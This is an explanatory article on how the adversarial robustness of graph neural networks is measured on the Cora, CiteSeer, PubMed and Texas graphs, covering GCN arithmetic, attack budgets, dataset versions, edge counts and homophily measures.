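# Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and Texas: measuring the robustness of graph neural networks with clean and attacked accuracy

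## Node classification and what a robustness figure measures

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a representation of each node by combining the node's own data with that of its neighbours. GNNs are applied to data such as molecules, social networks and payment records, but most published tests use a few small public graphs. In three of these, Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations between them. In a fourth, Texas, the nodes are a university department's web pages and the edges are links between them.

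Researchers also use these graphs to measure robustness, meaning how accurate a model's predictions remain when someone alters the graph to cause errors. They usually report two percentages, the model's accuracy on the original graph and its accuracy on the altered one.

### Papers, citations and hidden labels

Each node in Cora is a paper. Its features are 1,433 numbers that record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper, but not their order (a "bag of words"). An edge joins two papers if one cites the other, and most researchers ignore the direction of the citation. Each paper's label, or class, is one of seven research topics.

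Node classification is the task of predicting a node's class from its features, its edges and the known classes of some other nodes. It is semi-supervised when only some nodes have labels during training but the model uses the features and edges of all nodes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on only 20 labelled papers per class, or 140 of the 2,708 papers in Cora.

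These tests nearly always use the transductive setting. Unlike the test images for a photograph classifier, which are normally kept out of training, the test nodes are in the graph throughout training, with their features and edges, and only their labels are missing. Anyone who tampers with a test node's edges has therefore also tampered with the training data.

### The GCN layer, worked by hand

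Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the undefended reference in most robustness studies. One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

$H^{(l)}$ is the table of node representations that go into layer $l$, with one row per node. For the first layer, it is the table of features. $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. $\tilde{A}$ is the same matrix with a loop added from every node to itself, so that each node's own features are included. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the number of links each node has, including the loop. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, which are the same for every node. $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

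The matrix notation makes this look harder than it is. For a single node $i$ the layer amounts to

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

where $j$ runs over the node itself and its neighbours, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of links, loops included. It is a kind of weighted average (loosely speaking, since the weights need not add up to 1), and a neighbour with many links counts for less than a neighbour with few. The standard model stacks two such layers and ends with a softmax, a function that turns the final scores into class probabilities.

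In a small example with five papers, A, B, C and D are about neural networks and E is about genetics. The only two features are whether a paper contains the word "neuron" and whether it contains the word "gene". Paper A contains both, so its features are (1, 1). B, C and D have (1, 0), and E has (0, 1). The citations are A–B, B–C, B–D and D–E. The task is to predict the class of A.

To keep the arithmetic short, use one layer and let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that the two output numbers serve directly as the scores for neural networks and for genetics. (ReLU changes nothing here, because no number is negative.) Counting loops, A has 2 links and B has 4:

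$$h_A = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\cdot 2}}(1,1) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2\cdot 4}}(1,0) = (0.854,\ 0.500)$$

The first score is higher, so the model correctly predicts neural networks. A's own words alone would have given the two classes equal scores, so the correct prediction depends on the citation link to B.

Now an attacker adds one edge, A–E. A then has 3 links, E has 3 and B still has 4:

$$h_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(1,1) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3\cdot 4}}(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0,1) = (0.622,\ 0.667)$$

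The prediction flips to genetics, although paper A's text has not changed. E's features entered the sum, and B's share of it shrank from 0.354 to 0.289.

The attacker can also affect A's classification without changing A's own links or features. Adding an edge B–E would raise B's link count to 5, which would lower A's first score from 0.854 to 0.816. In a two-layer model, E's features would also reach A through B. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of adversarial attacks on GNNs for node classification, calls this indirect kind an influencer attack.

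The example is deliberately easy to attack, because A is exactly on the boundary between two classes and has only one neighbour, so one edge is enough to flip its prediction. Nodes with many neighbours are harder to flip, and Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* that earlier evaluations tended to pick too few of them as targets.

### The basic terms

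Clean accuracy is the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly on the original graph, and attacked accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack has altered the graph. Papers also call attacked accuracy perturbed, robust or adversarial accuracy. Some report the misclassification rate instead, which is one minus the accuracy, so lower is better.

The budget is the largest number of edges an attacker may add or delete in total. Some authors give it as a count. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) gives it as a share of all edges when the attack targets the whole test set, and as a share of a node's degree (its number of neighbours) when the attack targets that node alone. The five-paper graph had four edges, so the one added edge was a budget of 25%.

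An evasion attack alters the graph after training, so the model's weights stay the same. The attack on paper A was an evasion attack, because $W$ did not change. A poisoning attack alters the graph before training, so the false edges also distort the learned weights. Evasion is the easier problem for an attacker because the model is fixed. Zügner and colleagues nevertheless considered it unrealistic in the transductive setting, where the model trains on the same graph that contains the test nodes and so has to be retrained on the altered graph.

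A global attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole test set, while a targeted attack aims at one chosen node at a time. In either case, an attacker without access to the model under test usually works out the changes on a stand-in, called a surrogate model, before applying them to the real target. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) assumes an attacker who has all the features, edges and training labels but knows nothing about the model, and it uses a simplified two-layer GCN as the surrogate.

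Homophily is the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class, and heterophily is the opposite tendency. The most common measure is the edge homophily ratio, which *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) defines as the fraction of edges whose two ends share a class. For the five papers, it is 3/4 before the attack and 3/5 after. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (2022) also describes node homophily, which is the fraction of a node's neighbours that share its class, averaged over all nodes. This is 0.70 rather than 0.75 on the original five-paper graph, so a homophily figure needs to be reported with its definition. The GCN's averaging step helps most when neighbours share a class, and attackers tend to undermine it by joining nodes from different communities.

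The MLP baseline is a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network that receives the node features and ignores the edges. Kipf and Welling measured 55.1% accuracy for it on Cora and 81.5% for the GCN, and the gap is a fair indication of how much the citations improved accuracy in that experiment. An attack that changes only edges cannot affect the MLP, so its accuracy is a natural floor. If a GNN scores below it, ignoring the graph would give better accuracy.

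### Reading one entry

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense that adds synthetic nodes to an attacked graph. It reports that under Metattack, the global poisoning attack of Zügner and Günnemann, an ordinary GCN's accuracy on Cora falls from 83.5 ± 0.4% at a perturbation rate of 0% to 47.5 ± 1.9% at 25% (mean ± standard deviation over 10 runs). *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2020) reports the same two means and describes the settings used to obtain them.

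This version of Cora has 2,485 nodes, each representing a paper, and 5,069 edges. The test set contains 80% of the papers, or 1,988. The GCN classifies about 1,660 of these correctly on the clean graph and about 944 after the attack, a drop of about 716 papers, or 36 percentage points.

At 25%, the attacker can make 1,267 changes. That is a large number relative to the graph's 5,069 real edges, though it is a tiny fraction of the roughly 3.1 million pairs of papers that the attacker could connect or disconnect. Jin and colleagues note that attackers mostly add edges rather than delete them. If all 1,267 changes are additions, one in five edges in the attacked graph is false. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions that many attacks assume a freedom to rewrite arbitrary edges that a real adversary may not have.

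A model with no edges is a better baseline for the 47.5% than uniform guessing among seven classes, which would give about 14%. Jin and colleagues ran the same GCN with the whole graph structure removed, which turns it into an MLP, and it scored 62.1%. So about 21 of the 36 lost points correspond to losing whatever the citations contributed, and the other 15 or so are lost because the poisoned graph is worse than no graph. Zügner and Günnemann had already reported that their attack could push GNNs below a baseline of this sort.

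The 47.5% is also the result of only one attack. A better attack might lower accuracy further within the same budget, so the figure does not guarantee that a GCN keeps 47.5% accuracy when a quarter of the edges change. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, never a lower one.

Another table in the same paper lists the GCN's clean accuracy on Cora as 81.4 ± 1.0%. The difference need not be an error, because this table covers Nettack, the targeted attack of Zügner and colleagues, and measures accuracy on a different set of papers: the attacked test nodes, which have a degree above 10. The budget is also counted in changes per target node rather than as a percentage of edges. At a budget of five changes per node, the GCN's accuracy falls to 55.5%.

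The entry includes none of these settings. The table below lists the choices behind 83.5 and 47.5, each with an alternative that other researchers used.

| Choice | Behind this entry | A different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version | Largest connected component of Cora (the biggest part in which a path of edges links every pair of nodes): 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges | Kipf and Welling: the whole graph, 2,708 nodes, 5,429 edges |
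| Split | Random: 10% training, 10% validation, 80% test | Kipf and Welling: 140 training, 500 validation and 1,000 test nodes |
| Tuning | Default settings from the GCN authors' code | Ngo and colleagues: settings chosen afresh on the validation nodes of each split |
| Attack | Metattack in its "Meta-Self" variant, computed on a surrogate | Mujkanovic and colleagues: attacks with full knowledge of the model |
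| Budget | 25% of all edges | Mujkanovic and colleagues: 2.5% in their main comparison of global poisoning attacks |
| Number of runs | 10 | Ngo and colleagues: 5 splits with 3 runs on each |

Some of these choices change the result a lot. With everything else equal, the GCN loses 36 points with a budget of 25% but only 7 with a budget of 5%, which leaves it at 76.6%. Less visible choices matter too. Ngo and colleagues reran seven attacks and eight defenses under one protocol, in more than 453,000 experiments, and found that the choice of target nodes and the way the attacked model was trained could completely distort how well an attack appears to work.

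## The four datasets: sources, contents and versions

The data in all four graphs are older than the GCN and were collected for other purposes. Later researchers cut the collections down, turned them into graphs and shared the files, and some changed the contents but kept the name. Accuracy reported "on Cora" may therefore refer to any of several graphs.

### Where the data came from

Cora was a search portal for computer science papers. McCallum, Nigam and colleagues described it in *Automating the Construction of Internet Portals with Machine Learning* (2000). Their software found papers on the web, extracted their titles, authors and references, and sorted the papers by topic. Giles, Bollacker and Lawrence (1998) presented CiteSeer as an automatic citation index that parses the reference lists of papers found online to work out which paper cites which.

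Sen, Namata and colleagues (2008) turned a small part of each collection into a graph for *Collective Classification in Network Data*, an article on methods that label linked items together instead of one at a time. Namata, London and colleagues (2012) added a third graph, of diabetes papers from the medical database PubMed.

Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed became a standard set through Yang, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2016), who introduced a method called Planetoid. They published processed copies of the three graphs, each with a fixed split into training, validation and test nodes, and Kipf and Welling used the same files. "The Planetoid version" of a dataset means one of these copies. Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) complained in *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* that researchers had tested a number of new models on only these three graphs and their fixed splits.

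Texas comes from WebKB, a Carnegie Mellon University project that collected web pages from the computer science departments of several universities. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2020) made graphs from the pages of three of these universities, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin, to test the Geom-GCN model. They also used three other graphs with low homophily. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily*, call these six graphs the de facto standard for testing models designed for heterophily.

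### What the graphs contain

The figures below describe each whole graph, before anyone removes nodes from it, with each edge counted once.

| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Average degree | Edge homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 1,433 | 7 | 3.90 | 0.81 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,676 | 3,703 | 6 | 2.81 | 0.74 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,327 | 500 | 3 | 4.50 | 0.80 |
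| Texas | 183 | 295 | 1,703 | 5 | 3.22 | 0.11 |

The node counts, edge counts and homophily ratios come from *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*. The feature and class counts of the citation graphs are those of Jin and colleagues, and the feature count of Texas is Pei and colleagues' own. The average degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes, since every edge gives a neighbour to two nodes. (*Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* lists six classes for Cora and seven for CiteSeer. This looks like a slip, because Jin, Shchur and Ngo and their colleagues all have them the other way round.)

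CiteSeer and PubMed have the same structure as Cora, with papers as nodes, citations as edges and words as features, but the three graphs differ greatly in how narrow their classes are. Cora's seven classes are areas of machine learning, such as neural networks, reinforcement learning and genetic algorithms. CiteSeer's six are broader fields of computer science, including databases, information retrieval and human–computer interaction. PubMed's three are type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes and diabetes that researchers induce in laboratory animals.

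The features of the Texas web pages also record words, and there are over nine times as many words as pages. Each page's class is its type: student, faculty, staff, course or project. Platonov and colleagues counted 33, 1, 18, 101 and 30 pages in the five classes, which their table numbers but does not name. The largest class has 55% of the pages. The smallest has only one page, which can't be in both the training set and the test set, so no model can learn that class and then be tested on it.

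Texas differs from the other datasets in the last column of the table. Only about 32 of its 295 links join pages of the same kind, while about 4,300 of Cora's 5,278 edges join papers on the same topic. Two linked Texas pages have an 11% chance of being the same kind, compared with 37% for two pages picked at random. The random figure is that high mainly because so many pages are in the largest class. Presumably students link to their courses and supervisors more often than to each other.

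Because edge homophily depends on class sizes in this way, some authors prefer a corrected measure. One is class homophily, in the terms of Luan, Hua and colleagues (2021), in *Is Heterophily A Real Nightmare For Graph Neural Networks*:

$$H_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\left[h_k - \frac{n_k}{N}\right]_+$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $h_k$ is the share of links from nodes of class $k$ that lead to nodes of the same class, and $n_k/N$ is that class's share of all nodes. The bracket with the plus sign replaces negative values with zero, so a class with 55% of the nodes adds to the total only if more than 55% of its links stay within the class.

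### Cora, Cora ML and Cora Full

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018) extracted two more graphs from the original Cora collection. One of them, Cora Full, covers many more topics than ordinary Cora. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* lists it with 19,793 papers, 63,421 edges, 70 classes and an edge homophily of 0.57. Shchur and colleagues dropped three classes with fewer than 50 papers and kept only the largest connected component, which left 18,703 papers in 67 classes. Readers can confuse Cora Full with ordinary Cora if they see only the name and not the size. With the same training procedure and the same number of labelled papers per class, Shchur and colleagues measured 81.5% accuracy for a GCN on Cora and 62.2% on Cora Full.

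Cora ML is easier to confuse with the original Cora. It also contains machine learning papers in seven classes, but it has 2,995 papers and 2,879 word features instead of 1,433. Zügner and colleagues used it when they introduced Nettack, and Mujkanovic and colleagues used it to test defenses. Its largest connected component has 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges, for an average degree of 5.7, compared with 4.1 in the largest component of the original. Predictions for nodes with more neighbours are generally harder to flip, so an attack may well look weaker on Cora ML for that reason alone. The quickest way to tell which of the two a paper used is to check the number of features.

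### The whole graph or its largest component

Jin and colleagues kept only the largest connected component of each graph, following the papers that introduced Nettack and Metattack. Shchur and colleagues did the same in a study unrelated to attacks. This removes 223 papers (8%) and 209 edges from Cora, and 1,217 papers (37%) and 1,008 edges from CiteSeer. It removes nothing from PubMed, because its 19,717 papers already form one component.

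CiteSeer's 1,217 missing papers are not a random sample, because they have fewer links than the papers that remain. A connected piece with $k$ nodes needs at least $k-1$ edges, so the missing papers, with 1,008 edges among them, must form at least 209 separate pieces. Their average degree is at most 1.7, compared with 3.5 in the remaining component. A GCN has few neighbours to average for such papers, and one false edge can make up half of a paper's neighbourhood. Two accuracies reported "on CiteSeer" can therefore be measured on quite different sets of papers, even when the models and split proportions are identical.

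The Planetoid test file omits 15 of the CiteSeer papers that have no edges. Kipf and Welling's loading code fills the gaps with nodes that have all-zero features and no class, which is why CiteSeer has 3,327 nodes in these files and 3,312 in the earlier release. The standard test set excludes these 15 nodes, but a random split over all 3,327 can include them. Code that takes the position of the largest entry in a label vector as the class will then assign them to the first class. A search for nodes with all-zero features will find them, and keeping only the largest component removes them.

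### How people count the edges

Published edge counts differ partly because some authors count directed links and others ignore direction. Kipf and Welling give 5,429 edges for Cora, 151 more than the 5,278 in the table. Their figure is probably the number of citations in the original files. Two papers that cite each other account for two citations but only one undirected edge.

PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library for GNNs, lists Cora with 10,556 edges, which is twice 5,278 because the library stores every undirected edge once in each direction. For CiteSeer it lists 9,104 edges, or twice 4,552. This is still fewer than 4,676, probably because the library deletes links from a paper to itself.

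The edge counts for the university graphs vary in the same way. Pei and colleagues give 309 edges for Texas, compared with 295 in the table above. For Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin together, Platonov and colleagues give 295 to 499 edges, while *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* gives 280 to 466. PubMed has 44,324 edges in Shchur and colleagues, 44,325 in Ngo and colleagues, 44,327 in the table and 44,338 in Jin and colleagues, a difference too small to matter in practice.

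The doubled count can cause the most serious error, because many authors set the attacker's budget as a share of all edges. A budget of 5% allows 253 changes if Cora has 5,069 edges and 271 if it has 5,429. If a programmer takes 5% of the 10,556 stored entries and lets the attacker change that many undirected edges, the budget becomes 527, about twice what the paper would state. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, raising the Metattack budget on Cora from 5% to 10% lowered the GCN's accuracy by another six points, so this mistake could substantially affect results.

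### Binary and weighted words

In Cora and CiteSeer, as Sen and colleagues released them, each feature is 1 if a particular word occurs in the paper and 0 if it does not. The PubMed release has TF-IDF weights instead, which increase with the number of times a word occurs in a paper and decrease with the number of papers that contain it. Ngo and colleagues describe the features of all three citation graphs as binary, which is incorrect for PubMed. Kipf and Welling divide each paper's features by their sum, so the inputs to their model are fractions even for Cora.

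This matters little for an ordinary GCN, but more for methods that treat a paper as a set of words. GCN-Jaccard, one of the defenses that Jin and colleagues tested, deletes an edge if the two papers it connects have too low a Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in at least one of them. Applying it to weighted features requires a rule for when a paper counts as containing a word, for example when the word's weight is above zero. Attacks that switch a feature from 0 to 1 also need a new definition of a single change on PubMed, and their results there are hard to compare with results on Cora unless the study gives that definition.

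### Duplicates

The best-documented duplicates are in Squirrel and Chameleon, two graphs of Wikipedia articles that often appear in the same tables as Texas. Both are among the six graphs that Pei and colleagues used. Platonov and colleagues found that 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277 were duplicates, with the same outgoing links and exactly the same monthly traffic as another node. Since the classes are bands of traffic, a model can label a duplicate in the test set by matching its links to those of a copy in the training set. GraphSAGE, a common GNN, scored 74.9% on Chameleon's duplicates and 46.2% on its other nodes.

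Platonov and colleagues report no such duplicates in Texas, but they object to its size and unbalanced classes. An average over all six graphs still includes the two faulty ones, so the Texas figure is a better guide to how a model does on Texas.

### Checking an edge count

Ngo and colleagues list Cora with 2,708 nodes and 5,069 edges. Kipf and Welling list the same number of nodes but 5,429 edges, which is 360 more. The difference between citations and undirected edges explains 151 of these, and the other 209 are unexplained.

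The dataset table of Jin and colleagues, in the paper that introduced a defense called Pro-GNN, shows where the rest went. It covers only the largest connected components, and it gives Cora 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges. Shchur and colleagues give the same two numbers, also for the component. CiteSeer provides a second test:

| Source | Cora nodes | Cora edges | CiteSeer nodes | CiteSeer edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
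| *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (whole graph) | 2,708 | 5,278 | 3,327 | 4,676 |
| Jin and colleagues (largest component) | 2,485 | 5,069 | 2,110 | 3,668 |
| Shchur and colleagues (largest component) | 2,485 | 5,069 | 2,110 | 3,668 |
| Ngo and colleagues | 2,708 | 5,069 | 3,327 | 3,668 |

So 5,069 is the edge count of the largest connected component. For both datasets, Ngo and colleagues combined the node count of the whole graph with the edge count of the component. One mismatch might have been a typing error, but two of the same kind suggest that the numbers came from two different sources. The same mistake would not show in PubMed, because its largest connected component is the whole graph.

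The table alone does not show which graph they attacked. They reused code from DeepRobust, the library in which Jin and colleagues released Pro-GNN, and the component's edge counts may have come from there. With their split, the test set would have 2,166 papers on the whole of Cora and 1,988 on the component, so the released splits should show which graph they used.

The mix-up does not change the strength of their attacks, because they set the budget as one to five changes per target node, but it would matter to anyone who used the numbers in their table for another purpose. The CiteSeer row implies an average degree of 2.2, but the actual average is 2.8 for the whole graph and 3.5 for the component. A budget of 5% of CiteSeer's edges is 183 changes with the component's edge count and 233 with the whole graph's.

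Anyone running a new experiment can do the same check on the loaded data in a few lines of code. The code merges the two directions of each edge, deletes any loops, and counts the nodes and edges, first in the whole graph and then in its largest connected component. Cora should have 2,708 nodes and 5,278 edges in the whole graph, and 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges in the largest component. If the first count gives 2,485 nodes, the loading code has already discarded the rest of the graph, as some libraries do by default.

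## What these datasets can and cannot test

An attacker who changes only edges cannot lower the accuracy of a model that ignores them. The MLP baseline and a program that gives every node the same label both ignore edges, so their attacked accuracy equals their clean accuracy at any budget, but this doesn't show how to use a graph safely. Attacked accuracy is informative only on datasets where the graph helps, because there a model must rely on edges to get a good clean score, which exposes it to the attack.

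An MLP is immune only to attacks on edges. An attacker who can change a node's words could well do more damage to an MLP than to a GCN, because an MLP uses no neighbours' features that would dilute the change. When Ngo and colleagues attacked the features of undefended GNNs, they succeeded on about 95% of low-degree nodes but only 12% of high-degree ones.

### How much the edges help

Measuring how much the edges contribute to accuracy requires an MLP, which ignores them, and a GCN trained on the same split. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* reports results for both models on all four datasets, using 48% of the nodes for training and averaging over ten splits. Kipf and Welling report both for the three citation graphs (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed), with only 20 labelled papers per class.

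| Dataset | Training labels | MLP | GCN | Gain from edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 20 per class | 55.1% | 81.5% | +26.4 |
| Cora | 48% of nodes | 74.8% | 87.3% | +12.5 |
| CiteSeer | 20 per class | 46.5% | 70.3% | +23.8 |
| CiteSeer | 48% of nodes | 72.4% | 76.7% | +4.3 |
| PubMed | 20 per class | 71.4% | 79.0% | +7.6 |
| PubMed | 48% of nodes | 86.7% | 87.4% | +0.7 |
| Texas | 48% of nodes | 81.9% | 59.5% | −22.4 |

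The gain depends on the split as well as the dataset. With more labels, the MLP learns more from the words alone, so the citations add less. The usual robustness split, with 10% of nodes for training, seems to fall in between. On Cora, Jin and colleagues report 83.5% accuracy with the citations and 62.1% without them, a gain of about 21 points.

On PubMed with 48% of the labels, a defense that discarded every citation would lose less than one point of clean accuracy and become immune to edge attacks. It would be hard for a defense that uses the citations to do better, so this setting barely tests robustness. Cora is a much better test, because discarding its citations would lower clean accuracy by 12 to 26 points.

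On Texas, the edges make the GCN less accurate. It scores 59.5%, only about four points more than labelling every page with the largest class would. Most of the other GNNs in the comparison also score below the MLP. GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, scores 58.4%, and MixHop, which also uses more distant neighbours, scores 77.8%. Geom-GCN, which Pei and colleagues made the Texas graph to test, scores 67.6%. GraphSAGE (82.4%) and the paper's own model, H2GCN (up to 84.9%), score slightly higher than the MLP, but the larger lead amounts to about one more correct page in a test set of 37.

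GraphSAGE and H2GCN probably score as they do because they both keep a node's own representation separate from the average of its neighbours, so they can learn to rely mostly on a page's own words. A GCN layer mixes the two in proportions that the graph fixes in advance. But even a GNN that can ignore the graph may not learn to do so. Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues found in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* that GNNs tend to overfit the graph structure, using it even when ignoring it would give a better solution.

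A GNN can do well on Texas by behaving almost like an MLP, and it will then resist edge attacks because it barely uses the edges. Suppose a paper reports an attacked accuracy on Texas of 75% for its new defense and 50% for a GCN. The defense beats the GCN by 25 points but falls about 7 points short of an MLP, which would score about 82% under the same attack. Papers that report attacked accuracy on Texas should therefore include the MLP's score on the same split.

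### The defense that deleted every edge

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues tested GNNGuard, a defense that uses feature similarity to estimate how relevant two linked nodes are to each other and prunes the edges that score low. On Chameleon, the heterophilous graph of Wikipedia articles, GNNGuard pruned every edge. The misclassification rate was 0.00% for every attack and stayed there as the attack budget rose.

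For each experiment, the benchmark picks 50 target nodes that the model classifies correctly on the clean graph, then counts how many of them the model misclassifies after the attack. If the model uses no edges before or after the attack, its predictions don't change, so the count must be zero. Choosing targets this way also hides any clean accuracy lost by ignoring the edges, because nodes that the model already misclassified are excluded. A model with 30% clean accuracy could score a perfect zero.

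The loss of accuracy on Chameleon was probably considerable. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* reports 59.8% accuracy there for a GCN and 46.4% for an MLP, although some of that gap must come from the duplicate nodes that Platonov and colleagues found.

Ngo and colleagues say that GNNGuard pruned the edges, and they count the result as a weakness. But they interpret low misclassification rates in two different ways. In the main text, they call another defense, RUNG, the best on heterophilous graphs because it brings the rate under most attacks down to about 2%. In an appendix, they take the fall in RUNG's rate, from 18.6% on the citation graphs to 1.5% on the heterophilous ones, as a sign that the defense becomes unstable. The rates alone can't show which reading is right, because RUNG also prunes or downweights edges between nodes with very different features. A low rate could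 mean that it resisted the attack or that it had mostly stopped using the graph.

Three more figures would usually show how much of a defense's robustness comes from spotting bad edges and how much from using fewer edges: the defended model's clean accuracy, an MLP's accuracy on the same split, and the share of the original edges that the defense kept. They would help on the citation graphs too. GNNGuard is the strongest defense there, with an average misclassification rate of 5.0% when the attacker can change one edge after training, but without those figures a reader can't tell how much each effect contributes to that result.

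### Edge homophily and adjusted homophily

People usually judge whether a graph will help by its homophily. Edge homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class, is easy to misread because it depends on the number and sizes of the classes. If 90% of the nodes belong to one class, even random edges will mostly join nodes of the same class.

Adjusted homophily, the measure that Platonov and colleagues prefer, subtracts what chance would produce:

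$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h_{\text{edge}} - r}{1 - r}, \qquad r = p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_C^2$$

Here $h_{\text{edge}}$ is edge homophily, $C$ is the number of classes, and $p_k$ is the share of all edge ends that belong to class $k$ (the sum of its nodes' degrees divided by twice the number of edges). The square of $p_k$ is the chance that two edge ends picked at random both belong to class $k$. The chance term $r$ is then the edge homophily expected if the same nodes were linked at random but kept their degrees. An adjusted homophily of 1 means every edge stays within a class, 0 means there are as many same-class edges as expected by chance, and a negative value means there are fewer.

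The two measures can differ widely, as they do in the small graph of five papers before the attack on paper A. Its edge homophily is 0.75. The four neural network papers have seven of the eight edge ends, and the genetics paper has one. If edge ends were paired at random, the expected edge homophily would be $(7^2 + 1^2)/8^2 = 0.78$. Adjusted homophily is therefore $(0.75 - 0.78)/(1 - 0.78)$, or about −0.14, which makes the graph slightly heterophilous by this measure.

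Edge homophily can be misleading in the same way on real graphs. Questions, one of the graphs that Platonov and colleagues collected, links users of a question-and-answer site, and 97% of the users are in one class. Its edge homophily is 0.84, higher than Cora's 0.81, but its adjusted homophily is 0.02.

For Texas, the two measures agree. With five classes the chance term cannot be smaller than 0.2, so an edge homophily of 0.11 means an adjusted homophily of −0.11 or lower. (Class homophily, the other corrected measure, replaces negative terms with zero and so cannot show this. *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* found that it can also be unreliable in other ways.)

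Edges can be useful even when homophily is low. If a graph has two classes and every edge joins nodes of different classes, edge homophily is zero, but averaging over the neighbours swaps the features of the two classes, so a model can still tell them apart. Luan and colleagues use an example of this kind, and they also tested the idea on 280 synthetic graphs with five classes and edge homophily from 0.005 to 0.95. GCN accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point at a homophily between 0.1 and 0.2. This agrees with their theory, which puts the minimum at 1/7, or about 0.14, for graphs built in this way.

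Even adjusted homophily is no substitute for running the MLP. Platonov and colleagues also report label informativeness, the share of the uncertainty about a node's class that knowing a neighbour's class removes. It can be high even when neighbours nearly always belong to different classes, if they differ predictably.

### How homophily shapes attacks and defenses

In a homophilous graph such as Cora, a GCN relies on neighbouring papers sharing a topic, so the obvious attack is to add links between papers on different topics. These links also tend to join papers with few words in common, so GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard remove links between dissimilar papers. This defence works as long as the real edges mostly join similar nodes.

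In a heterophilous graph, many real edges resemble those an attacker would add. A student's page and a professor's page can use quite different words, yet the link between them can be genuine and informative. A defense that removes links between dissimilar nodes will therefore remove good edges along with bad ones, and on Chameleon, GNNGuard removed them all. An attacker also can't rely on simply adding neighbours from other classes, since these may fit the pattern the model has learned.

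In Ngo and colleagues' benchmark, the ranking of attacks depends on the type of graph. They compared seven attacks on undefended models, using the three citation graphs and two Wikipedia graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel. Nettack had the best average rank on the citation graphs, 1.64, but averaged 5.48 on the Wikipedia graphs. FGA, which picks edges by the gradient of the model's loss, improved from 3.10 to 1.92, and Ngo and colleagues' own baseline, L¹D-RND, which picks edges largely at random, improved from 6.27 to 2.33. Testing with Nettack alone would have made a GCN look nearly invulnerable on Squirrel. With one edge changed after training, Nettack made the GCN misclassify 1.9% of the targets, while PR-BCD, which searches random blocks of possible edges, made it misclassify 69.9%.

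Across the seven attacks and the undefended models, one changed edge caused more errors on average on the Wikipedia graphs (34.0%) than on the citation graphs (27.8%). Five changed edges caused more errors on the citation graphs (52.2%) than on the Wikipedia graphs (46.9%). With defenses, the Wikipedia graphs had fewer errors on average at every budget from one to five edges (16% to 23%, compared with 20% to 41% on the citation graphs). Ngo and colleagues suggest that heterophilous graphs are more resistant, but it is at least as likely that some of the defended models had stopped using the edges, as GNNGuard did.

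These results are weak evidence about heterophily in general. The benchmark's node counts for Chameleon and Squirrel match the original files, which include duplicate nodes. The Wikipedia graphs also have many more links per node than the citation graphs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of homophily. It does show that a ranking of attacks or defenses from Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed may not hold on other graphs. These three graphs have such similar homophily that agreement among them is little evidence that a ranking will hold elsewhere.

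### Few nodes, few neighbours and informative words

The most obvious limit of Texas is its size. An attack budget of 5% allows only 14 changes to the graph. Platonov and colleagues warn that graphs with 183 to 251 nodes can give unstable and statistically insignificant results, citing the high standard deviations in earlier papers. They also object to measuring accuracy when classes are so uneven. A model could miss every page in Texas's class of 18 and lose only about 10 points of accuracy.

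The citation graphs are large enough for fairly stable averages, but their nodes have fewer than five neighbours on average, which makes attacks much easier. Ngo and colleagues averaged the misclassification rates of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD on undefended models by the degree of the target:

| Degree of target node | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
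| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

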